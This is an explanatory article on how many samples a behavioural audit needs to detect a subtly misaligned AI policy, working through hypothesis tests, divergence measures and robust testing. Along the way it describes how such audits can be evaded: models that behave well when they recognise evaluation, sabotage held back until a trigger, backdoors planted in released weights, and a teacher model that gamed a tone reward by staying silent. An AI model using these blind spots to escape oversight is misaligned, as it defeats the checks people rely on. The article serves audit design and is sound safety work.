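# How many samples it takes to detect a subtly misaligned AI policy by auditing its behaviour

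## The audit as a choice between two distributions

In a behavioural audit, the auditor judges an AI system by its responses to inputs, without inspecting its internals. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators carry out such audits through benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and checks on services already in use. A subtly misaligned system is hard to detect because it departs from what its developers or users intend so slightly or so seldom that most of its responses look like a safe system's. The theory of hypothesis testing provides much of the answer to how many responses an auditor needs in that case.

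A
 language model's harm rate is the probability that a reviewer finds one of its responses harmful, on a stated distribution of prompts. If the model answers 1,000 test prompts and a reviewer finds no harmful answers, that result nearly rules out a harm rate of 1%, at which its probability would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The probability is 37% at a harm rate of 0.1% and 90% at 0.01%, so the result is very little evidence against a rate of 0.01%. A clean result also does little to distinguish between two low rates. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

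These figures also assume that the prompts give the model a chance to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI for sabotage of safety research and found none. They warned that a model inclined to sabotage research might do so only when highly confident of not being caught, "or await some other trigger".

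### How an audit runs

A policy gives each input a probability distribution over responses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), evaluators often sample only one output per prompt, especially when they test jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), as though each prompt either always or never produced harmful output.

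At each step of the audit, the auditor either draws an input from an audit distribution or chooses one deliberately, perhaps based on earlier responses. The policy produces a response, which a judge, either a person or another model, may reduce to a score or a verdict. After n observations, the auditor decides whether the policy is safe or unsafe.

P is the distribution of one observation when the policy is safe, and Q is its distribution when the policy is unsafe. Both describe only what the auditor records, which is much less than everything the policy could do. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers the extreme case of a system that recognises the evaluation and behaves well throughout it. P and Q are then identical, so no number of samples can separate them, and the two policies may still differ in any way outside the test. A less extreme mismatch arises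 when the audit distribution has too few of the inputs that matter. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain few snowy roads and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. A harm rate therefore always depends on how it was measured as well as on the model. Kaur points out that the elicitation method, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol can each change the rate while the model stays the same.

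The judge adds errors too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by two numbers: the true positive rate, which is the share of bad responses that it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. The failure rate that the auditor observes is then

observed rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate.

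Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 5.85% of all responses if the true harm rate were 1%, and 6.7% if it were 2%. In either case, most of the flags would be mistakes. When Souly and colleagues used a model judge to look for sabotage, it flagged some transcripts, but every flag they checked by hand was a false positive.

### The two errors

A false alarm means calling a safe policy unsafe, and its probability is alpha. A miss means passing an unsafe policy, and its probability is beta. An auditor can avoid either error alone without any data, for example by passing every policy and so never raising a false alarm. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) defines the sample complexity as the smallest number of samples, n, at which some decision rule keeps both error probabilities below their stated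 limits.

The usual statistical terms, type I and type II error, can mislead in the literature on AI audits because testers start from different assumptions. A type I error means wrongly rejecting the starting assumption. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, mostly assume that the system complies with the rule in question, so a type I error is a false alarm. Feng and colleagues assume that the failure rate is too high until the data show otherwise, so their type I error is a miss.

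The choice determines who has to produce the evidence. If the auditor must overturn a presumption of compliance, a developer gains nothing by handing over more data. Cen and Alur stress that failing to overturn the presumption does not confirm compliance. A clean run of 1,000 prompts adds little to that presumption unless someone has also worked out how probable the same run would be under Q.

### Three measures of difference

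The decision is harder when P and Q are closer together, and there are three common ways to measure how close they are. Each formula sums over all possible observations x.

- Total variation distance: d(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]
- Hellinger divergence: h²(P,Q) = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

The total variation distance d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. One such event is the auditor raising the alarm, which has probability alpha under P and 1 − beta under Q. These probabilities differ by at most d, so alpha + beta is at least 1 − d whatever rule the auditor uses. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out to minimise this sum of errors.

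The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under P than under Q. KL divergence is the average of this ratio when the data come from P, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Unlike KL divergence, Hellinger divergence is symmetric. Its reciprocal gives, up to constant factors, the number of samples a test needs to keep both error rates within the same fixed limit.

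Now suppose the audit records only whether each observed behaviour is harmful, and the harm rate is 1% under the safe policy and 2% under the unsafe one. Each observation is then equivalent to a toss of a heavily biased coin.

- Total variation: ½(|0.01 − 0.02| + |0.99 − 0.98|) = 0.01
- KL: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.00312 nats, or 0.00391 nats in the other direction
- Hellinger: 1 − √(0.01 × 0.02) − √(0.99 × 0.98) = 0.00087

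The auditor learns almost nothing from a single response here, since the two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.99. With the imperfect judge described above, which flags 5.85% of responses from one policy and 6.7% from the other, D(P||Q) falls from 0.00312 to 0.00060 nats, so each response provides about a fifth as much evidence.

The three measures behave differently over many independent samples. The probability of a whole run of observations is the product of the individual probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so KL adds across samples, and 1,000 verdicts carry 1,000 × 0.00312 = 3.12 nats. KL also adds within a single response. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences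 at each token. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes KL's popularity among practitioners to this property. For Hellinger, the overlap Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) multiplies across samples, so it falls from 0.99913 for one verdict to 0.42 for 1,000.

Total variation follows neither rule. Two verdicts give 0.0197, slightly less than twice 0.01, because when one response is harmful and the other harmless, they are evidence for different policies and partly cancel. A thousand verdicts give about 0.82, whereas adding the distances would give 10, which is impossible for a difference of probabilities. The best rule for a thousand verdicts is to raise the alarm at 15 or more harmful responses, which has a false alarm rate of 8% and a miss rate of 10%. The distance for one sample also doesn't determine the distance for many. A fair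 coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart after one toss and only about 0.25 apart after 1,000. A coin that never lands heads and one that does so 1% of the time are also 0.01 apart after one toss, but 0.99996 apart after 1,000.

These figures are easy to compute for identical coins, since only the number of heads matters. For products of many different coins, Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel proved in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (2024) that exact computation is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Bounds exist, but the simple upper and lower bounds that *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) starts from can differ by a factor of n.

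One weakness of KL is that it can be infinite. If a safe policy never produces a harmful response and an unsafe one does so 1% of the time, D(P||Q) is 0.01005 nats but D(Q||P) is infinite, because a single harmful response rules out the safe policy. With language models, KL can also be infinite for trivial reasons. Price and colleagues mention a filter for swear words, and a server that picks each token from the 20 most probable candidates while another picks from the top 30. Either difference makes some text impossible under one distribution but only unlikely under the other.

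### Slightly different everywhere, or very different somewhere

An unsafe policy can be close to a safe one in two ways. It may differ slightly on every input, for example with a harm rate of 2% instead of 1%. Or it may match the safe policy exactly except on one or more trigger inputs, where it behaves very differently. The trigger rate, epsilon, is the probability that a single audit input contains a trigger.

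Suppose the harm rate jumps from 1% to 90% on trigger inputs. The KL divergence on such an input is 2.22 nats, about 713 times the 0.00312 nats of the small uniform shift. If one input in 713 is a trigger, the average divergence per observation is the same in both cases.

| | Small shift on every input | Large shift on 1 input in 713 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, safe policy | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate, unsafe policy | 2% everywhere | 90% on triggers, 1% elsewhere |
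| Overall harm rate, unsafe policy | 2% | 1.12% |
| Average KL, P to Q (nats) | 0.00312 | 0.00312 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| Hellinger divergence | 0.00087 | 0.00083 |

The two shifts have the same average, but the uniform shift puts a little evidence in every response, while the rare one puts none in nearly all of them. Under the rare shift, about a quarter of audits with 1,000 random prompts would contain no trigger, and in those audits the two policies give exactly the same distribution of records.

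The equality in the table also depends on the auditor recording each input along with its verdict and knowing which inputs are triggers. An auditor who keeps only a tally of verdicts has to distinguish a harm rate of 1.12% from one of 1%. The divergence is then about 0.00007 nats, some 43 times smaller.

### What the auditor knows and sees

The audit is easiest when the auditor knows both policies, as when a developer holds a clean model and a tampered copy and wants to find out which of them a server is running. More often the auditor knows only the safe policy, or can at least draw samples from it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) studies this case. It takes the model weights that Meta released as the reference P, lets Q be whatever a commercial provider serves under the same name, and tests whether P = Q. An auditor may also know only the unsafe policy, such as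 a published model with a known backdoor (unwanted behaviour planted in a model so that it appears only when a trigger is present), and check whether other models behave the same way. An auditor who knows neither policy has to test against a standard, such as a maximum failure rate. An auditor who knows less generally needs more samples, because one test then has to cover many possible versions of Q.

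What the auditor may see varies separately. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. It is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).
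- Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, among them the probabilities that the model gives to each token, and may include permission to train the model further.
- White-box access opens up the whole model, and an auditor who uses it to study the internals has gone beyond a behavioural audit.

Verdicts, text and token probabilities can thus be ranked by how much evidence they give the auditor. A verdict summarises the text, so it cannot contain more evidence than the text does. Kaur applies this principle, the data processing inequality, to red-teaming and concludes that rescoring the results cannot raise the limit on what they show. Two policies that each give harmful responses 1% of the time produce the same proportion of harmful verdicts on average, even if one policy's harmful responses are far more dangerous. Token probabilities provide more evidence than text because the auditor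 can read off how likely a response was instead of estimating it by repeated sampling.

### Different from the reference, or unsafe

Much of the best statistical work on auditing language models tests whether a model has changed, and a detected change is easy to mistake for evidence of danger. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Most of the causes they consider are mundane. A provider may store the weights at lower precision to save money, add a watermark to the text, or implement a setting incorrectly.

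This gap widens as the test becomes more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests one token at a time, compares the average log probabilities, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new data). Almost any update would trigger it, so it is a good way to learn that a provider has changed the model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the resulting model is harmful.

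One remedy is to test for change in a behaviour that matters and to allow for some of it. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They send each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, score both responses for a trait such as toxicity, and raise an alarm only when the two distributions of scores differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models. For one of these, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, with a false alarm rate below 5%. This test is much closer to what a safety auditor wants, but its distance measure doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so a model that had become much less toxic would also fail.

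An improvement over an earlier model does not show that the new model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the new model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The new rate could still be unacceptable if the predecessor's was high enough. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's account of its limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

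A test against a reference can also pass an unsafe model, because the reference itself may be unsafe. If someone had planted a backdoor in the original weights before their release, a provider that served those weights faithfully would pass every test of equality.

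## The number of samples when both policies are known

A developer who has a clean model and a tampered copy may want to find out which one a server is running. The developer can compute both P and Q, but doesn't know which of them produced the responses. Few real audits start with this much knowledge, but the number of samples needed in this case is a lower bound for harder cases. The results below assume independent samples, which the auditor can get by drawing each prompt at random and opening a new conversation for it.

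### The best test

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, did not hope to learn whether any single hypothesis was true. They looked for rules of behaviour that would keep errors rare in the long run. They fixed the false alarm rate and asked which rule then has the lowest miss rate. The best rule uses the likelihood ratio of the whole run of observations,

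P(x₁)P(x₂)…P(xₙ) / Q(x₁)Q(x₂)…Q(xₙ),

and raises the alarm when this ratio falls to a threshold k or below, with k set so that the false alarm rate is alpha.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same false alarm rate. Each rule amounts to a list of runs on which the auditor raises the alarm. Once the runs on both lists are removed, the rest of each list has the same total probability under P. Every remaining run on the likelihood-ratio list is at least 1/k times as probable under Q as under P, while every remaining run on the other list is less than 1/k times as probable. The auditor therefore catches the unsafe policy at least as often with the likelihood-ratio rule. Statisticians often call this result the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

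The auditor adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the verdicts. If the harm rate is 1% under P and 2% under Q, each harmless verdict adds ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102 to the total and each harmful one subtracts ln 2 = 0.693, so one harmful verdict cancels about 68 harmless ones. For a fixed number of samples, the total depends only on the number of harmful verdicts, so the best test is a limit on that number. An auditor who has the full text and can run both models would instead add up the log-likelihood ratios of the texts.

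A test that uses a worse statistic misses more often with the same data and false alarm rate. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the task is to detect a doubling of the standard deviation from five observations of a normal distribution with a known mean, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best test measures the spread around the known mean and misses the doubling 42% of the time. A test using the ordinary sample variance, which measures the spread around the sample's own mean, misses it 49% of the time.

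The lemma does not specify alpha and beta, and Neyman and Pearson left the choice to the investigator. They compared it to a court weighing the risk of convicting an innocent man against that of acquitting a guilty one.

### Stein's lemma

The likelihood-ratio test is the best one for any n, but its error rates usually have no simple formula. Stein's lemma gives the rate at which the miss rate falls as n grows. Let βₙ be the lowest miss rate of any test on n samples whose false alarm rate is at most alpha. For every fixed alpha strictly between 0 and 1,

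−(1/n) ln βₙ → D(P||Q) as n → ∞.

The best miss rate falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D = D(P||Q). Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove this in two parts, both using the law of large numbers. If the policy is safe, F/n converges to D as n grows, where F is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole run.

One half of the proof shows that some test does this well. The auditor picks a small positive number c and passes the policy whenever F is greater than n(D − c). A safe policy almost always passes once n is large, so the false alarm rate drops below alpha. Every run that passes is less probable under Q than under P by a factor of at least exp(n(D − c)). The probabilities of these runs under P add up to at most 1, so the miss rate, which is their total probability under Q, is at most exp(−n(D − c)).

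The other half shows that no test does better. Any test with a false alarm rate of alpha passes a set of runs whose probability under P is at least 1 − alpha. For nearly all runs from a safe policy, F is below n(D + c), and such a run is at least exp(−n(D + c)) times as probable under Q as under P. The unsafe policy therefore passes with a probability of at least about (1 − alpha) exp(−n(D + c)). Since c can be arbitrarily small, no test's miss rate can fall at an exponential rate greater than D, the rate given by the first half. Alpha affects only the factor in front, so this limit holds even for an auditor who tolerates false alarms 99.9% of the time.

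The direction of the divergence depends on which error rate the auditor fixes. If the auditor fixes the miss rate and minimises the false alarm rate, the exponent contains D(Q||P) instead of D(P||Q). With harm rates of 1% under P and 2% under Q, D(Q||P) is 0.00391 nats per verdict and D(P||Q) is 0.00312.

### Why 4,600 responses are too few

Polyanskiy and Wu turn the lemma into a rule of thumb for the sample size, n ≈ ln(1/beta)/D(P||Q). Suppose that D(P||Q) is 0.001 nats per response, which is about the divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 52.2% of the time. With alpha at 5% and beta at 1%, the rule gives ln(100)/0.001, or about 4,600 responses. But with that many responses, the best test would miss the unsafe policy about 8% of the time, rather than the intended 1%.

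A better estimate takes account of chance variation in F. When P and Q are close, F is roughly normal, with a mean of nD under P and −nD under Q, and a variance of about 2nD under both. Let z_alpha and z_beta be the numbers of standard deviations that cut off tails of alpha and beta in a normal distribution, here 1.645 and 2.326. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor has to put the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below nD. To keep misses at 1%, the threshold must also be 2.326 standard deviations above −nD. Both are possible only if the distance between the two means, 2nD, is at least 1.645 + 2.326 standard deviations of √(2nD) each. Solving for n gives

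n ≈ (z_alpha + z_beta)² / (2D),

which is about 7,900.

Stein's rule has no term for alpha, because alpha stops mattering only in the limit. Strassen refined the lemma by adding the next terms of the expansion, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, give with explicit bounds for finite n:

ln βₙ = −nD + z_alpha σ√n − ½ ln n + a bounded term,

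where σ² is the variance of the log-likelihood ratio of one observation under P, here about 2D = 0.002. At 4,600 responses the leading term is −4.6 and the square-root term is +5.0, so the correction is larger than the quantity it corrects. The leading term grows in proportion to n and wins eventually, but slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate the rule with a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. At 0.001 nats per sample, the rule gives 92,000 samples for that case. For two normal distributions with equal variances, where the formula with z_alpha and z_beta is exact, the true number is about 134,000.

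Stein's estimate isn't a lower bound either. The data processing inequality gives one that holds for every n. The decision to pass or to raise the alarm is itself a summary of the data, so it cannot carry more divergence than the nD in the data. A decision with error rates of 5% and 1% carries

0.95 ln(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.99) = 4.18 nats,

so no test can reach those error rates with fewer than 4,177 responses.

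### When both errors must shrink

An auditor who wants both errors to become very rare has to accept a slower rate. The governing quantity is the Chernoff information,

C(P,Q) = −ln of the smallest value of Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ), for λ between 0 and 1.

The lowest possible sum of the two error rates falls as exp(−nC). *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* proves that this minimum is at most exp(−nC) for every n.

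For close policies, C is about a quarter of D, which follows from the two bell curves. If alpha is fixed, the threshold can stay near nD, so an unsafe policy passes only if chance raises F by nearly 2nD. If both errors must shrink together, the threshold has to sit halfway between the means, and a rise of nD is enough for a miss. The exponent of a normal tail grows with the square of the distance, so half the distance gives a quarter of the exponent.

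If D is 0.001, C is about 0.00025. Setting exp(−nC) to 1% then gives 18,400 responses, enough to guarantee that both errors are below 1%. The normal approximation gives 10,800, so the Chernoff estimate is higher than necessary, while Stein's is too low in this example.

Neither formula is reliable for small samples. Lungu and Kontoyiannis computed the exact miss rate for 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time under P and 25% under Q. With a false alarm rate of 0.137%, the true miss rate is 1.4%. Stein's lemma suggests about one in a million, and Strassen's refinement gives 9.6%. When they lowered the false alarm rate to 0.006%, the true miss rate was 0.098, but Strassen's formula gave 84.2, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their own expansion, which treats both errors as small, gave 0.083. For a small audit with strict limits, computing the error rates exactly is safer,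 and this is easy for a count of harmful verdicts.

### Very unequal error limits

Asymptotic formulas such as these don't directly give a sample complexity. For equal limits, where each error rate may be at most δ, there is a simple answer that holds for finite samples:

n is ln(1/δ)/h²(P,Q), up to constant factors.

This inverse-Hellinger rule agrees with the Chernoff estimate when P and Q are close, because C and h² are then nearly equal. The rule can fail when the two error limits are very different. In general, the Hellinger divergence only places n between ln(1/larger limit)/h² and ln(1/smaller limit)/h², up to constant factors. With limits of 10% and one in a million, the upper end of this range is six times the lower.

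Pensia and colleagues use two coins to show that the number of samples needed can lie at either end of the range. One coin never lands heads and the other does so with a small probability. Suppose that the safe policy never gives a harmful response, the unsafe one does so 1% of the time, and the auditor accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing an unsafe policy. A single harmful response proves the policy unsafe, so an auditor who raises the alarm only after seeing one will never raise a false alarm. The auditor needs 230 responses, because an unsafe policy has about a 10% chance of giving no harmful response in that many.

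Suppose instead that the safe policy attaches a certain warning to 1% of its responses and the unsafe policy never does. The only evidence that a policy is unsafe is then a long run of responses without the warning. For a safe policy to produce such a run only once in a million audits, the run must be about 1,370 responses long. This is roughly six times as many responses as in the reverse case, the ratio of ln(1,000,000) to ln(10), even though the Hellinger divergence is symmetric and therefore the same in both cases.

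The main theorem of Pensia and colleagues gives the sample complexity up to constants for almost all limits. They state it for an auditor who starts with a probability for each policy. Let π be the prior probability that the policy is unsafe, assumed to be at most one half, and let δ now be the overall probability of a wrong decision. An auditor who passes everything without looking is wrong with probability π, so a test is useful only if δ is smaller. There are three regimes, with the ranges for π = 1/1,000 in brackets:

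- **δ between π/100 and π/4 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).** The number of samples is roughly the auditor's initial uncertainty about the policy, measured as entropy, divided by the information that one response gives about it.
- **δ between π² and π/100 (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000).** The auditor can do about as well as possible by running a weaker test several times on fresh data and taking the majority verdict.
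- **δ below π² (less than 1 in 1,000,000).** The inverse-Hellinger rule holds, and the prior no longer matters.

When the two errors have separate limits, the inverse-Hellinger rule is safe as long as the smaller limit is not much below the square of the larger. The square of 5% is 0.25%, so the rule is safe for limits of 5% and 1%, but not for a 5% limit on false alarms and a one-in-a-million limit on misses.

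The division into regimes turned out to be an artefact of the proof. Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced it with one formula for every δ up to π/16:

λ = ln((1−π)/δ) / [ln(π/δ) + ln((1−π)/δ)]

N = 2λ ln(π/δ) / [−ln Σ Q(x)^λ P(x)^(1−λ)]

Apart from rounding, the sample complexity lies between N/4 and N. With even odds, an overall error of 1% and a divergence of 0.001 nats, N is about 15,600, so the sample complexity is between about 3,900 and 15,600. The normal approximation gives 10,800, which is within this range. The range is too wide to set an exact budget, but it can rule out a plan that is ten times too small.

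### A rise in a harm rate that is not zero

Many audits come down to whether a harm rate has risen from a known baseline b to b + Δ. Among n responses from the safe policy, the number of harmful ones averages nb, with a standard deviation of √(nb(1−b)). The unsafe policy produces nΔ more on average, with nearly the same standard deviation if Δ is small. As before, the gap between the averages has to cover z_alpha + z_beta standard deviations:

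nΔ = (z_alpha + z_beta) √(nb(1−b)), so n ≈ (z_alpha + z_beta)² b(1−b)/Δ².

The formula is the earlier one in another form, since D is approximately Δ²/(2b(1−b)) for a small rise.

Detecting a rise in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 1.1%, with the same error limits of 5% and 1%, takes about 160,000 responses. The safe policy would give about 1,600 harmful responses and the unsafe one 1,760, with a standard deviation of about 40, and the auditor would raise the alarm at roughly 1,665. Most of the responses are needed to distinguish the 160 extra harmful ones from ordinary variation in the 1,600. If the baseline were zero, detecting a rise of the same 0.1 percentage points would take only about 4,600 responses.

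| Harm rate, safe policy | Harm rate, unsafe policy | Responses, by the formula | Responses, using each policy's own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 14,200 | 14,900 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1,419,000 | 1,427,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,560 | 2,390 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 156,000 | 165,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1,575,000 | 1,667,000 |

Halving Δ quadruples the number of samples needed. A lower baseline reduces that number if the auditor is looking for a rise of a fixed number of percentage points, but increases it if the rise is a fixed proportion of the baseline. Detecting a relative increase of a tenth takes about ten times as many samples at a baseline of 1% as at 10%, and ten times as many again at 0.1%. The formula underestimates the number needed for large increases, such as a doubling, because the unsafe policy's count then varies noticeably more than the safe policy's.

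### What a one-bit verdict loses

The figures in the table are for a perfect judge. The judge in the earlier example flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, so when the true harm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, its flag rate rises from 5.85% to 5.935%. Because the baseline flag rate is nearly six times as high and the rise is smaller, the formula gives 1.2 million responses instead of about 160,000.

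By the data processing inequality, even a judge that makes no mistakes can lose evidence by reducing a response to one bit. The loss depends on which question the judge answers. Suppose that 1.9% of responses are mildly harmful under both policies, while 0.1% are severely harmful under the safe policy and 0.6% under the unsafe one. If the judge records all three grades, the divergence is 0.00322 nats per response. If it reports only whether a response is harmful at all, the rates are 2% and 2.5% and the divergence drops to 0.00055 nats. If it reports only whether a response is severely harmful, the divergence is still 0.00322 nats to three significant figures. With the usual limits of 5% and 1%, the audit would take about 14,000 responses if the judge reports any harm and about 2,200 if it reports only severe harm.

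Kazemi and colleagues proved that using the best one-bit summary multiplies the sample complexity by at most a factor on the order of the logarithm of that complexity. A summary with more grades reduces this increase, and once the number of grades reaches about that logarithm, the increase is at most a constant factor. They also showed that letting each verdict's criterion depend on earlier verdicts cannot reduce the number of samples by much more than a factor of four. So an auditor who knows both policies can choose one good criterion at the start and keep it.

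The best criterion, however, is whether the likelihood ratio of a response is above or below some cutoff. The guarantee does not cover a judge who looks for harm, because that is a different criterion. The feature that best distinguishes a tampered copy from a clean model could be a turn of phrase that no judge would flag.

### When the auditor knows the policies only approximately

Small errors in P matter because the differences an audit looks for are also small. Suppose the auditor believes the harm rates are 1% and 1.1%, but each could be off by 0.025 percentage points. In the worst case, the true rates are 1.025% and 1.075%, so the gap is half as wide and the audit takes about 640,000 responses. If each rate could be off by 0.05 points, both policies might have a rate of 1.05%, and no number of responses would be enough. Providers update their models and the mix of users' prompts changes,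 so a baseline measured last month could easily be off by that much.

Robust testing deals with this problem for distributions in general. The auditor assumes that the true distribution lies within a total variation distance η of P if the policy is safe, and within η of Q if it is unsafe. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test can do badly here because a single observation that is a million times more probable under Q than under P can outweigh thousands of others, and the auditor's probability estimates are most likely to be wrong for such rare events. In 1965 Huber showed that the best remedy is to clip the likelihood ratio of each observation, replacing values beyond an upper or lower limit with the limit itself. The clipped test is the ordinary test for the "least favourable" pair of distributions, one within η of P and the other within η of Q, that are hardest to tell apart. An auditor can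 compute this pair efficiently and apply the inverse-Hellinger rule to it. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends Stein's lemma to sets of possible distributions, including cases where the alternative varies arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that the sample complexity stays the same up to a constant factor if the error η is at most two ninths of h². For the example with 0.001 nats per response, that limit is about 0.00006, or one response in 18,000. To rely on this guarantee, the auditor would have to know the distribution of a safe model's responses extremely well.

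With larger errors, the number of samples needed can rise abruptly. Vallinayagam and colleagues give an example with three possible observations. One occurs at a rate of 2u under P and never under Q, where u is a small number, and the other two differ only slightly in frequency. The rare observation provides most of the evidence. If η equals u, though, its true rate could be u under both policies, and it would then provide no evidence. For u = 0.001, the inverse-Hellinger rule gives about six times the original number of samples when η is 0.0005 and 32 times when η is 0.001. The jump grows as u gets smaller, and even a proportionally tiny increase in η can then multiply the number of samples many times over.

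Overestimating η therefore wastes samples, but underestimating it can be worse. In the same example, Vallinayagam and colleagues calibrated the clipped test to an η slightly below the true value and chose the least favourable distributions that the true value allows. As the number of samples grew, the probability of one of the two errors went to 1.

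## How much harm a small divergence allows

Developers often limit how far training can move a language model by penalising its KL divergence from an earlier version. If P is the earlier, safe policy and Q is the retrained one, the penalty usually applies to D(Q||P). A small divergence still allows some extra harm, and the data processing inequality gives the exact limit.

Let p be the probability of a harmful response under P and p′ the probability under Q. For a verdict of harmful or harmless, the inequality is

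p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] ≤ D(Q||P).

The left side grows as p′ rises above p, and the highest possible harm rate is the p′ at which the two sides are equal. If p is 0.0001 and D(Q||P) is 0.001 nats, the highest rate is about 0.0008, so harmful responses can become about eight times as common. The divergence alone cannot give a tighter limit, because some policy always reaches this one. In this example, that policy makes every harmful response about eight times as likely and every harmless response very slightly less likely.

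Pinsker's inequality is simpler and better known. It limits the total variation distance to √(D/2), which is 0.022 here, so it allows a harm rate of up to 2.25%, about 27 times the true limit. *TMS* (2026) uses the inequality to bound how much fine-tuning can change any score between 0 and 1, but with √(2D), which is twice as large. Pinsker's bound is nearly exact for events with a probability near one half, but it does not depend on p, so it is too loose for rare harms.

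### The direction of the divergence

Suppose the safe policy P never deletes a user's files. D(Q||P) is infinite if the unsafe policy Q ever deletes them, so any finite limit on D(Q||P) rules out deletions. But a limit of 0.001 nats on D(P||Q) allows about 1,000 deletions per million responses.

The table gives the highest number of harmful responses per million under the unsafe policy when the divergence is 0.001 nats.

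| Safe policy | Limit from KL, Q to P | Limit from KL, P to Q | Limit from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 22,400 |
| 1 | 226 | 1,010 | 22,400 |
| 100 | 817 | 1,360 | 22,500 |
| 10,000 | 14,800 | 15,100 | 32,400 |
| 500,000 | 522,000 | 522,000 | 522,000 |

The direction matters a great deal for harms that the safe policy almost never causes, and hardly at all for common ones.

Developers seldom have a fully trusted policy to use as P; they have a base model that has learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose people never take some action, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.05% because its training data do not rule it out. The divergence from people to the base model is then only 0.0005 nats. If a retrained policy is identical to the base model,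 the divergence from the policy to the base model is zero, but the divergence from the policy to people is infinite.

### Small differences in every token

A per-token limit on divergence can look much stricter than it is, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of 0.5 nats, which is enough for a harm rate to rise from 0.01% to 8.6%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives this accumulation as a reason that training on long reasoning traces causes broad changes in behaviour.

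Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited its total divergence from the base model over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats over 256 tokens, the model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

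With a budget of 10 nats, the model made the same switch less completely. By the event bound, even 10 nats can make an outcome certain if its original probability was at least e^−10, or about one in 22,000. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to the 10-nat model's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat model's in 89%. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

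### What an audit can miss at scale

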